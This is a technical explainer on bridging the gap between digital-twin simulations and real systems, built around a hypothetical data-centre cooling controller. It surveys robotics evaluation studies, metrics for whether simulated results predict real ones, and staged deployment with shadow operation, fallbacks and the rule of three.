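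The penalty also creates a slower problem by keeping the controller near the operators' old habits. The logs therefore never gain the warm-water data that would reduce the uncertainty, and someone still has to run warm-water trials deliberately to collect that data.

### Shorter simulated runs

Errors build up over a simulated run. Besides lowering the discount factor, the team can limit them by starting each run from a situation in the real logs and ending it after an hour (four steps). With the earlier one-step error of 0.05 °C, and 90% of the accumulated error carrying over to each new step, the twin is off by about 0.17 °C after an hour, compared with 0.5 °C in a long run.

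A one-hour run doesn't score what happens after the hour ends, so developers usually add an estimate of the future score from that point. If that estimate comes from long runs of the same twin, it brings the long-run errors back. Because the runs start from logged situations, training also covers only what can be reached within an hour of something the operators have already done.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

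Dann and colleagues work on the simulator instead of the policy. They want it to minimise the largest error in any policy's score:

min<sub>*M*</sub> max<sub>π</sub> |*R*(π) − *M*(π)|

Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues use a loop. It starts with a simulator trained on existing data. A second neural network, the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which reveals where the simulator is most wrong. A policy then acts in the real environment and earns reward for reaching those situations. The simulator trains on the resulting data, and the loop repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that, if similar situations have similar values, the largest gap between real and simulated scores is at most a constant times the highest score this error-seeking policy could earn. Developers can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for dangerous errors.

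They tested the method on five control tasks, from a pendulum to the half-cheetah. The initial data contained few hard situations, such as feet hitting the ground or joints reaching their limits. In those situations, the method's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.2 times lower than that of a simulator trained in the usual way. On the pendulum, the error in hard situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

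The usual simulator in that comparison was trained only on the initial data, so part of the improvement may come from having more data in the right places. In a second, fairer experiment, both methods got a million steps in the real environment, and the researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies from the adversarially trained simulators came close to the best possible score in the real environment on all four tasks, while policies from the usual ones failed on three.

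The "real" environment in all these tests was another simulator. A million steps in the actual data centre would take about 28 years at 96 decisions a day, and during that time the policy would steer towards the conditions the twin predicts least accurately. Some of those conditions would be dangerous on live cooling equipment.

### Two methods from radio networks

*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews two other ways to train with an imperfect twin. A mobile network's twin typically traces radio waves as they bounce off buildings, so it will be wrong if a wall in the model is slightly out of place.

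The Bayesian method gives each plausible twin a probability based on prior knowledge and measurements, then trains the policy across twins drawn according to those probabilities. In one simulated test, four devices shared a channel to a base station, and the twin's model of interference between simultaneous transmissions was uncertain. Training across many twins gave better results than training in the single most probable one, especially when there was little calibration data. The method takes more computation, however, and depends on a sensible choice of prior probabilities.

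Prediction-powered inference leaves the twin alone and corrects the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

corrected loss = loss on many synthetic cases + (loss against real answers − loss against the twin's answers)

The correction to the synthetic loss is calculated from a small set of real cases. Suppose a network that chooses a radio beam's direction has a loss of 0.20 on 10,000 synthetic cases. At 100 surveyed locations, its loss is 0.35 when compared with the measured best directions, but 0.22 when compared with the best directions according to the twin. The twin therefore understates the loss by 0.13 at these locations, and adding this to the synthetic loss gives a corrected loss of 0.33. The correction is recalculated during training as the network changes.

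The basic method needs some real data that the team hasn't used for calibration. With cross-validation, the team doesn't have to reserve data for this, because it calibrates several times and leaves out a different part of the data each time. The cross-validated version did best in a test on choosing beams. Treating the synthetic data as real had no clear benefit over using the few real measurements alone.

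A single correction can also do harm if the twin's errors vary from place to place. In a simulated city, the twin was inaccurate wherever buildings blocked the direct path to the base station. In those locations, the single correction led to larger errors than training on real data alone. Using separate corrections for blocked and unblocked locations reduced the errors everywhere.

Ruah and colleagues tested the Bayesian and loss-correction methods on different tasks, so their results don't show which is better. A team can also combine the two. Loss correction needs real examples of the exact task, and the team must repeat it for each new task. It would suit the cooling team's predictions of inlet temperatures, perhaps with separate corrections for hot and mild weather. It is probably harder to apply to a whole policy, because the controller's decisions determine which situations arise.

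### Finishing with real data

After training in the twin, the system can continue training on real equipment. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TwinBridge* with robots for five laboratory tasks, such as lifting the lid off a Petri dish. The twin supplied a starting policy and most of the training data for a network that estimates progress from camera images, so that the robot gets feedback before it finishes a task. During real practice, a person could take over whenever the robot went wrong.

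After at most 25 minutes of practice per task, the robots succeeded without help in 49 of their last 50 attempts. They succeeded in 46 without the twin-trained starting policy, and in 22 with a similar method that used neither that policy nor the progress network. The three-attempt difference is weak evidence for the starting policy, although Sun and colleagues also found that the policy sped up learning. The drop from 46 to 22 is much stronger evidence for the progress network.

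Another option is to mix a little real data into the simulated training set. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this and raised a robot's real-world success rate at putting away a marker pen from 60% to 92%.

A policy trained on real data from one place can perform much worse in others. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) further trained π<sub>0.5</sub>, a general-purpose robot policy, on 200 real demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen. It completed 67.8% of the steps there, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. Their own policy, trained only in simulation, completed 54.4% on average, with no similar drop between places. Baik and Lee first fitted the simulated robot's movements to the real one's, then trained the policy in 100 simulated houses.

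### Robots trained only in simulation

*MolmoB0T*, from the research institute Ai2, is the best-known 2026 result of this kind. Ai2 trained robot policies on 1.7 million demonstrations generated in simulated houses with randomised lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and used no real robot data. It then tested the policies on picking up and placing objects in four real settings. The main policy succeeded in 79.2% of its 120 trials, against 39.2% for π<sub>0.5</sub>, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real data.

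Much of the lead comes from the newer network rather than the simulated data. When the developers used the same data to train a network with the design of π<sub>0.5</sub>'s predecessor, π<sub>0</sub>, it succeeded in 46.5% of trials. The robot did worse at opening doors, grasping the handle in four of nine trials and opening the door in two, partly because of hardware faults. The simulator also can't model soft objects well, and *MolmoB0T* acknowledges that reliable deployment may still need data from the target environment.

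Other results are weaker. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35% average success on a real arm, with about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. These results show that simulation alone can teach a robot a lot, but the cooling team needs a much lower failure rate, because even a controller that worked four fifths of the time would be too unreliable to install.

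### One accurate twin or many rough ones

Developers disagree about whether to make one twin more accurate or train across many cruder versions. The clearest evidence for accuracy comes from *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026). Rizvi and Tomar trained policies to swing up and balance a pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from the learner. With no measurements, the policies scored about −771, where a score closer to zero is better. Ten measurement runs raised that to −344. Training on random masses and lengths from a wide range that included the true values gave only −749, because a policy that has to suit every pendulum is mediocre on each one. Once any measurements were available, randomising around the estimated mass and length made the results worse.

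Rizvi and Tomar's "real" pendulum obeyed the same equations as their simulator, so measurement could in principle remove the whole error. They say variety in training may help more when the simulator lacks a mechanism, and they cite earlier work in which just adding random forces worked well in such cases. Even in their own tests, training across a wide range helped when the first guess was far off and they had no measurements.

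The evidence for variety mostly comes from tests of robots with new objects and places. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained one policy in a twin of a real scene and another in "digital cousins", which keep the layout but swap in similar objects. The twin-trained policy put a box in a basket in all 10 trials in the original scene, but in only 30% of trials after the objects and background had changed. The cousin-trained policy succeeded in 80% of trials in both settings. With 10 trials, the twin-trained policy's advantage in the original scene could be luck, but its drop in the changed scene is large.

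Ranawaka and colleagues found less of a trade-off. When they added varied objects to the twin's training data, success at putting a pot on a stove rose by 50 percentage points for unfamiliar pots, and policies also improved on the original objects. On average, varied objects improved real success by 17% and varied layouts by 21%. But training with varied layouts raised success at storing the marker in new layouts only from 0% to 16%. *SimScale* (2026) reports that policies trained with varied simulated objects kept working on unfamiliar real ones, while the performance of rival methods dropped sharply.

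However, more variety does not always help. In *MolmoB0T*, more simulated houses made little difference when the number of demonstrations stayed the same, and more kinds of object soon stopped helping in real trials. In *TerraZero* (2026), a driving policy trained on five synthetic towns scored almost as well as policies trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. *TerraZero* attributes this to its randomisation scheme, but all the policies compared used that scheme, so the comparison mainly shows that the extra maps added little.

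Much of the disagreement goes away once a team specifies where the system will work. An accurate twin is better for a single known site, provided that the important parameters can be measured and the twin includes the right mechanisms. Training on varied simulations is better if the system will be used at many sites, if conditions will change, or if the twin lacks a mechanism that nobody can identify. The owner of one data centre should therefore start by measuring it, whereas a company selling the same controller to a hundred data centres needs it to work in halls it was not trained on.

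Most teams will need to measure some quantities and vary others during training. The cooling team can time the valve in an afternoon, and then has no reason to train for every delay from 2 to 8 minutes. It can't measure next summer's server load or how often somebody will prop a door open, so it should vary those.

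## Checking whether results in the twin predict real results

Once the cooling team has trained several controllers, it has to choose one, and it would rather compare them in the twin than in a live data centre. Whether the twin is suitable depends on what the team wants to know: how much each controller will save, which one is best, or why one fails. A twin may be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

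To choose from a shortlist of controllers, the team only needs the twin to rank them correctly. To decide whether to install a controller at all, it needs the twin to predict accurately how well that controller will perform. To improve a policy, it needs the twin to reproduce the reasons the policy fails. Suppose a policy overheats an inlet on one day in ten in both the twin and the building, but this happens on hot days in the twin and after sudden jumps in server load in the building. The twin's failure rate is correct, but the team will still train the policy for the wrong problem.

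### Measures of agreement

This table compares the real savings of four policies with the predictions of three rival twins. All the figures are invented.

| | Building | Twin X | Twin Y | Twin Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| Policy B | 9% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Policy C | 5% | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Policy D | 2% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Average error (points) | | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
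| Pearson correlation | | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean maximum rank violation (points) | | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Twin X ranks the policies correctly but gets the size of their savings wrong. If D were the only policy on offer, an owner who relied on twin X would pay 5% of the bill for a saving of 2%.

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the twin's scores and the real scores follow a straight line:

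*r* = Σ(*M*<sub>i</sub> − *M̄*)(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*) / √[Σ(*M*<sub>i</sub> − *M̄*)² × Σ(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)²]

Here *M*<sub>i</sub> and *R*<sub>i</sub> are policy *i*'s scores in the twin and in reality, and the bars mark averages. The correlation *r* is 1 if the plotted pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Adding eight to every prediction, or doubling them all, leaves *r* unchanged, so a high correlation is no evidence that the predicted scores are accurate.

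The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It does not account for how much a mistake matters, so twins Y and Z both score 0.8, even though Y swaps A and B, which are one point apart in the building, and Z swaps B and C, which are four points apart.

Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes the size of the mistake into account. If the twin puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the real difference between them, and otherwise it is zero. The team finds each policy's largest violation and averages these over the *n* policies:

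MMRV = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> violation(*i*, *j*)

For twin Z this is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 points. Lower is better.

None of these measures gives the owner's actual loss. Twin Z has the worst MMRV, yet it ranks A, the best policy, first. Twin Y ranks B first, and installing B costs the owner a point, or $20,000 a year. A team that will install only the top policy should calculate that loss too, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their regret score.

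### An exact ranking with inflated success rates

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested a twin of the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The robot's tasks include dropping household objects into a bin and placing one object between two others. Hickok compared five policies, none of which had been trained on real data from this set-up. Four were neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they had learned from demonstrations that people recorded in the twin. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code for planning and for placing objects but uses one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp them.

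Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts in the twin and on the real arm. Hickok matched the objects' positions by projecting their simulated outlines onto the real camera's view of the table.

| Policy | Successes in the twin (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 points |
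| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 points |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 22 | 8 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 points |

The two rankings are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Five policies have 120 possible orders, so luck would rarely produce an exact match. But the ranking is still uncertain, because the last two policies are only one success apart on the real arm, and chance could easily explain the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 there. When Hickok gave partial credit for tasks with four objects, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.90. The 95% interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, so the twin's ranking errors could average almost 17 points.

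The gaps between the policies' scores in the twin did not match those on the real arm. GR00T N1.7 beat MolmoAct2 by 31 points in the twin but by 9 on the real arm, while Galaxea 0.5's lead over GR00T N1.7 grew from 11 points in the twin to 29 on the real arm. A team could not have relied on this twin to decide whether a better policy was worth a higher price.

Hickok attributes part of the overstatement to a plastic bin. The real bin is much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocks it out of place more easily, and a run fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated runs and 3 of 9 real ones. Across all five policies, the twin produced 47 more successes than the real arm, but only 24 of those came from tasks with a bin, so the bin can't explain the whole gap. Some of the larger objects were also undersized in the twin,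 and the real arm was in a room not included in training.

Hickok recommends treating the twin's success rates as upper bounds. These bounds hold for each policy's total here, but not for every task. Galaxea 0.5 placed an object between two others six times on the real arm but only five times in the twin.

Hickok also compared reasons for failure, using two versions of an older GR00T policy. One trained on real demonstrations and ran on the real arm, and the other trained and ran in the twin. With familiar objects, most failures in both settings were bad placements (69% real, 62% simulated). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most were failed grasps or a wrong choice of object (74% real, 93% simulated). But when both versions failed at the same task, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The two versions had different training data, which may explain some of that mismatch.

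### SIMPLER on new tasks

The developers of SIMPLER, a robot simulator from 2024, reported a strong correlation between its results and real ones, and introduced MMRV to measure ranking mistakes. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested SIMPLER again alongside two other simulators. They ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks while changing the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. They ran 1,115 real trials, five for each combination of policy, task and change. SIMPLER's results leave out two of the tasks and the object changes.

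| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 12.8 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 6.0 points |
| REALM | 0.70 | 3.0 points |

SIMPLER did worst on changes of wording, with a Spearman correlation of 0.2 and an MMRV of 22.6 points. It still ranked the right policy first for changes of wording and appearance, but ranked the wrong one first for changes of layout. The re-test doesn't refute the 2024 result, because it used a different robot from SIMPLER's usual ones. But it means that a team can't take a simulator's published correlation as evidence about its own robot and tasks.

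The better figures also call for caution, because a random ranking of five policies reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The policies' real-world ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had at most 45 real trials for each kind of change.

Wang and colleagues also measured which changes hurt the policies most, on a scale from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging). On the real robot, unfamiliar objects scored 1.00, layout 0.68, wording 0.24 and appearance 0.01. The order was the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, layout scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30, so a developer who relied on it would work on layout first and neglect unfamiliar objects, the bigger weakness on the real robot.

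### What a better reconstruction improves

Many twins of robot workspaces now start from photographs or video. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. They compared two policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated runs per policy in each comparison. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of the nine comparisons, although simulated and real success rates differed by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, which involved moving a cup, the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real runs but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. Choosing the wrong policy there would have made little difference, since the real gap was one success in 20 runs.

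Altering the simulated scenes changed some of the other eight rankings. The robot's wrist cameras have very wide lenses, so they capture the ceiling. When Nishizawa and colleagues cut a hole in the simulated ceiling and changed nothing else, another ranking reversed. Rebuilding the scenes without a random 30% of the photographs reduced the correct choices to six of nine.

They then tried to predict from image quality which scenes would give reliable rankings. The best measure was right in 32 of 45 cases, but assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been right in 35. Checking image quality therefore can't yet replace real trials.

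More accurate object models seem to help with the levels. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, built two twins of the same two-armed robot station. For one, they used a printed board of known size to scale the objects, and estimated each object's mass and friction. The other followed a common open-source recipe, with sizes judged by eye, default physics, and collision shapes that filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs.

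Across ten combinations of task and policy, scores in the carefully built twin differed from the real scores by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 17.5 for the default twin. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 5.0 to 17.1 points. The carefully built twin's scores also had a higher Pearson correlation with the real ones, at 0.90 compared with 0.51, but the interval for that difference includes zero. It showed no sign of ranking the policies better. The real trials clearly separated the two policies on only two of the five tasks, and each twin ranked them correctly on one of those tasks and incorrectly on the other.

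Neither twin predicted well where in a task the robot would stop. About 42% of runs in the better twin, and 48.5% in the default one, would have to end at a different stage for the distribution of stopping points to match reality. One policy, trying to stack two blocks, scored zero in 13 of 20 real trials but in none of the simulated ones. Verma and colleagues suspect the cause is the simulated arm, which was the same in both twins.

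Kaedim employs everyone who wrote the paper, and its software built the better twin. Kaedim also paid for the real trials and built the default twin, using one photograph per object where the original recipe uses several. An outside company, Robocurve, ran and graded the real trials and controlled the scoring. That guards against bias in the real results, but not in the choice of default twin. The comparison also changed shapes, sizes, physics and scenery together, so it can't show which of them matters most.

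### Learned simulators

A learned simulator needs no hand-built objects. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on video of real robots. The model starts with the first camera images from a real trial and generates the next images from each action the policy chooses. The policy then chooses its next action from the generated images, as it would from real ones. GPT-4o grades the robot's progress in the resulting video from 0 to 5.

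Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 of these videos for eight policies and compared the policies' average grades with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real trials. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on a single H100 chip. Grading the videos pass or fail instead of on the six-point scale lowered the Spearman correlation to 0.922, probably because a glitch in the video, such as a vanishing object, can turn a nearly complete task into a failure.

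That Pearson correlation is the highest of any study here, but it concerns averages over many tasks, and a grade out of five is not a success rate. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines and operating theatres, and the grades still correlated at 0.970 with RoboArena. Nobody ran the robots in those settings, so this shows only that the order stayed much the same when the scenery changed.

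According to Hickok, *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that released world models often predict success for individual runs that are known to have failed. Automatic graders also make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 13 systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

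An evaluator with these faults can still rank policies well. Suppose it recognises every success but also counts 30% of failures as successes. A policy that really succeeds 60% of the time will appear to succeed 72% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time will appear to succeed 44% of the time. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The ranking becomes unreliable when one policy's failures look more like successes than another's, for instance when one policy sets a cup down neatly in slightly the wrong place and the other knocks it over.

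### Combining many simulated runs with a few paired trials

A team can use a twin that gives the wrong performance figures to estimate the real ones, as long as the team measures the twin's error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim. Ruah and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a training loss, and SureSim uses it to estimate a policy's success rate.

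The team draws a large random sample of the situations the policy will face and runs the policy in the twin on all of them. It then picks a small part of the sample at random and runs the real system on those situations too:

estimated success = twin's average over all situations + average of (real result − twin's result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 50 real trials, and the twin gives 66% for the same 50 situations but 62% for the whole sample. The estimated real success rate is 62 + (60 − 66) = 56%. It is lower than 60% because the twin's results suggest that the 50 situations were slightly easier than usual.

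Simulation can make the estimate more precise. With 50 real trials alone and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval would extend almost 14 points either way. How much simulation narrows this interval depends on how consistently the twin succeeds and fails in the same trials as the real system. The team can measure this as the correlation *r* between the paired outcomes.

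It also depends on the weight *w* that the team gives the twin:

estimated success = real average + *w* × (twin's average over all situations − twin's average over the pairs)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the twin. If the twin's outcomes vary as much as the real ones, the best weight is *r*. With plenty of simulated runs, the standard error is 6.9 × √(1 − *r*²) at that weight, compared with 6.9 × √(2 − 2*r*) when *w* is 1.

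| Correlation between paired outcomes | Standard error with the best weight | Standard error with full weight | Real trials needed for the same precision without the twin (best weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 263 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 points | 6.9 points | 67 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 points | 8.2 points | 55 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the twin is worth more than 200 extra real trials. At 0.3, it is worth about five, and giving it full weight makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. SureSim gives the simulator full weight, but Badithela and colleagues also offer a cautious version that combines its interval with one from the real trials alone. In their experiments with robot arms, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%.

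Success rates in the twin and in reality can correlate strongly across policies even when the outcomes of individual trials do not. In Hickok's study, the correlation across five policies was 0.90. But the counts of matching outcomes imply a trial-by-trial correlation of only about 0.2 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.3 for Galaxea 0.5, and up to about 0.75 for MolmoAct2. That twin would be good for judging which policy is better, but for most of the policies it would save few of the real trials needed to measure a success rate.

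SureSim's intervals are valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the team chooses the real trials at random from the situations it cares about. If the cooling team runs its paired trials only on mild days, it won't learn how wrong the twin is on other days.

### Policies optimised in the twin

All these checks use existing policies. When the team resumes optimising, the optimiser tends to pick a new policy whose performance the twin overestimates, so even if the twin ranks the existing policies perfectly, that is weak evidence of how the new one will perform in the real environment.

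This worry remains despite Hickok's result, in which the ranking held even though four of the five policies had trained in the twin. Those four learned by imitating people's demonstrations, so training did not reward them for exploiting the twin's mistakes. A controller that tries millions of actions and keeps those that score well is much more likely to find these mistakes.

Even imitation learning can make a test score misleading. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) studied a popular set of simulated robot tasks. In six of its ten object-handling tasks, the target object starts in the same place in all 50 standard test runs. After they trained π<sub>0.5</sub> further on one task, its success rate from the standard starting positions was still 100%, but its success rate with the object moved by up to 12 cm fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. All of these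 tests took place in simulation, so the loss is not a sim-to-real gap. But a team that ran paired trials only from the standard positions could find perfect agreement between simulation and reality and still miss this loss.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they adapted policies to REALM before testing them there. A little training raised the average Spearman correlation with the real ranking from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse at predicting which changes would hurt the policies' performance than it was with no adaptation, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise fixed movements.

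Li and colleagues argue that checks on programs for robots must be "reliable enough to trust under search", which is stricter than being right about a fixed list. The cooling team can test for this by running each newly optimised policy in paired trials and comparing the gap between its savings in the twin and in the building with the gaps for older policies. If the twin overstated the old policies' savings by one or two percentage points, and a new policy saves 16% in the twin but 10% in the building, the new policy is probably exploiting a fault in the twin. After repairing the fault and training again, the team will need new paired trials, because the next policy may exploit a different fault.

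## Moving from the twin to the real environment in stages

Every paired trial puts a controller in charge of real equipment, so the team has to decide when a new controller is ready for its first trial and how much it may control. Developers usually release a system in stages, each replacing another part of the simulation with its real counterpart. The team writes down beforehand the conditions for moving the controller to the next stage and for stopping it.

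### Five stages for the cooling controller

The figures in this table are invented, like the others for the data centre.

| Stage | What becomes real | What the team learns | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | The controller's finished code | Whether the program behaves like the trained policy | In 10,000 simulated days, no inlet passes 26.2 °C and the saving is at least 12% | An inlet passes 26.2 °C, or the program crashes |
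| Real hardware connected to the twin | The control computer, valves and thermometers | The effect of delays, rounding and lost messages | The hottest inlet stays within 0.2 °C of the software-only result | Temperatures swing, or the controller keeps sending commands after losing its readings |
| Shadow operation | The weather, server load, live readings and staff | Whether its choices make sense in real situations | For 60 days it makes every choice on time, and operators find none dangerous | Operators find a choice dangerous |
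| Limited control | The hall's response to its choices | Real temperatures and savings | The old safety system doesn't take over for 90 days, and the twin reads at most 0.5 °C too low | An inlet passes 27 °C, or the safety system takes over twice in a month |
| Wider conditions | Warmer water, hotter weather, nights without staff | Whether the results hold across the intended use | Each extension passes the same test as limited control | As for limited control, and the controller returns to the last range that worked |

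A 12% saving in the twin covers the controller's running costs even if the twin overstates the saving by the permitted seven percentage points. The 10,000 simulated days take less than five hours, so a crash at that stage wastes an afternoon. A crash during limited control could cost $200,000, so the team wants to find as many faults as it can in the early stages.

Carmakers use similar stages, several of which are defined in UN Regulation 171 on driver-assistance systems. In software-in-the-loop testing, code close to the final version runs on an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can begin long before the whole car is built. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real car on a test track or test bed and surrounds it with a virtual environment, so a bad decision can cause a collision with a virtual car instead of a real one.

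### Shadow operation

During shadow operation, the controller receives live readings and chooses a water temperature every 15 minutes, but its choices have no effect and the operators run the hall as before. This often reveals mundane faults. For example, one thermometer may report in Fahrenheit, or the readings may stop for two minutes every night while a server restarts. A twin built from cleaned logs would probably include neither fault.

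Regulation 171 mentions shadow mode under open-loop testing, in which the system receives inputs but its outputs have no effect on what happens next. This seriously limits what the test can reveal. Suppose the operators choose 12 °C at noon when the controller would have chosen 16 °C. The readings at 12:15 show the effect of 12 °C, and the controller bases its next choice on those readings. If its own choices would have warmed the hall slightly every 15 minutes until an inlet overheated at 4 p.m., 60 days of shadow operation would not reveal the problem.

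The team also cannot measure savings this way. It can start the twin from the measured temperatures and simulate what the controller's choice would have done, but the result is only as accurate as the twin. Agreement with the operators is a poor substitute measure, because a controller that always agreed with them would save nothing. The team should look at the disagreements instead. The controller makes 5,760 choices in sixty days, so operators might review the 100 that differ most from their own and another 100 picked at random.

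### Limited control and the fallback

Limited control is the first stage in which the controller's choices affect the hall. The team might keep the water temperature between 10 and 14 °C, run the controller only during office hours, and let the older safety system take over if an inlet gets too warm.

That fallback has to act early enough. If the hall warms by 0.1 °C a minute after a fault, and the safety system takes five minutes to have any effect, it must take over at 26.5 °C to keep the inlets below 27 °C. The team should test the takeover by disconnecting the controller on a cool day.

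A good fallback can also hide a controller's failures. If the team counts only overheated servers, it will record 90 days without a problem even if the safety system had to take over on ten of them. The team should therefore log each takeover as a controller failure. A takeover is also evidence that the twin differs from the real environment, because this controller never took an inlet above 26.2 °C in the twin.

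The team should widen the conditions one at a time. If it allows 18 °C water and sends the night staff home in the same week, it won't know which change caused any problem that follows. A retrained controller is a new policy and should go through the stages again, though the first two may take only a day or so.

### The rule of three

Suppose the controller has run for 300 days and no server has overheated. If the true chance of overheating were 1% a day, the chance of 300 days without overheating would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the daily rate is below 1%.

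To find this upper bound for any number of trials *n*, the team looks for the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done an operation several dozen times without a disaster and may be tempted to think the risk is zero. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30 cases.

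The bound falls slowly. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years. With one failure in 300 days, the bound is about 1.6%, and the team would need about 175 more days without a failure to lower it to 1%.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the rule assumes independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Days in a data centre are neither independent nor alike. If only ten of the 300 clean days were hotter than 30 °C, the upper bound on the probability of failure on a hot day is 26%. Running the controller in ten halls for 300 days gives 3,000 hall-days, but these provide less evidence than 3,000 independent days if all the halls share a climate and a software fault.

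After 90 days of limited control, the team can say only that the chance of the controller needing rescue is below about 3.3% a day. That is acceptable because there is a fallback. If the safety system works 99 times in 100, the chance of overheating is below about 0.03% a day. By the same rule, showing that it works that often takes about 300 successful test takeovers, most of which the team can run with the real hardware connected to the twin. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the controller and the safety system fail for unrelated reasons, which is false if both rely on the same faulty thermometer.

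A team that treats an upper bound as an estimate can make a bad decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations, and the 2022 page recommends using all the available information. If the cooling team assumed that servers overheat on 1% of days, it would expect losses of $730,000 a year, far more than the $80,000 that a controller saving 9% earns after its running costs. But if evidence from the twin and similar halls is equivalent to seeing about one failure in 2,000 days, adding 300 days without a failure gives one in 2,300. The expected loss is then about $32,000 a year, and the controller is worth installing. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the earlier evidence, so the decision depends on whether the twin is right about failures that nobody has seen.

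### Rare events

Real trials alone aren't enough to test for very rare failures. Siemens, which sells simulation software, says safety-relevant events involving automated cars are too infrequent for developers to rely on road mileage.

A twin can help by creating the rare situation on purpose. Say a chiller fails on one day in 500, and one day in ten is hotter than 30 °C. The team runs thousands of simulated days with both problems at once, and the controller lets an inlet overheat in 2% of them. The estimated daily rate is:

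1/500 × 1/10 × 0.02 = 0.000004

That is one failure in nearly 700 years. Confirming it with the rule of three would take about 750,000 clean days.

The estimate is fragile, though. It assumes that hot weather and chiller faults are unrelated, and if the chillers fail only on hot days, the rate is ten times higher. The 2% also comes entirely from the twin. If the two problems are unrelated, the real hall has a hot day with a failed chiller only about once in 14 years. The twin is most useful for rare situations like this, but their rarity also means there are hardly any measurements to compare it with.

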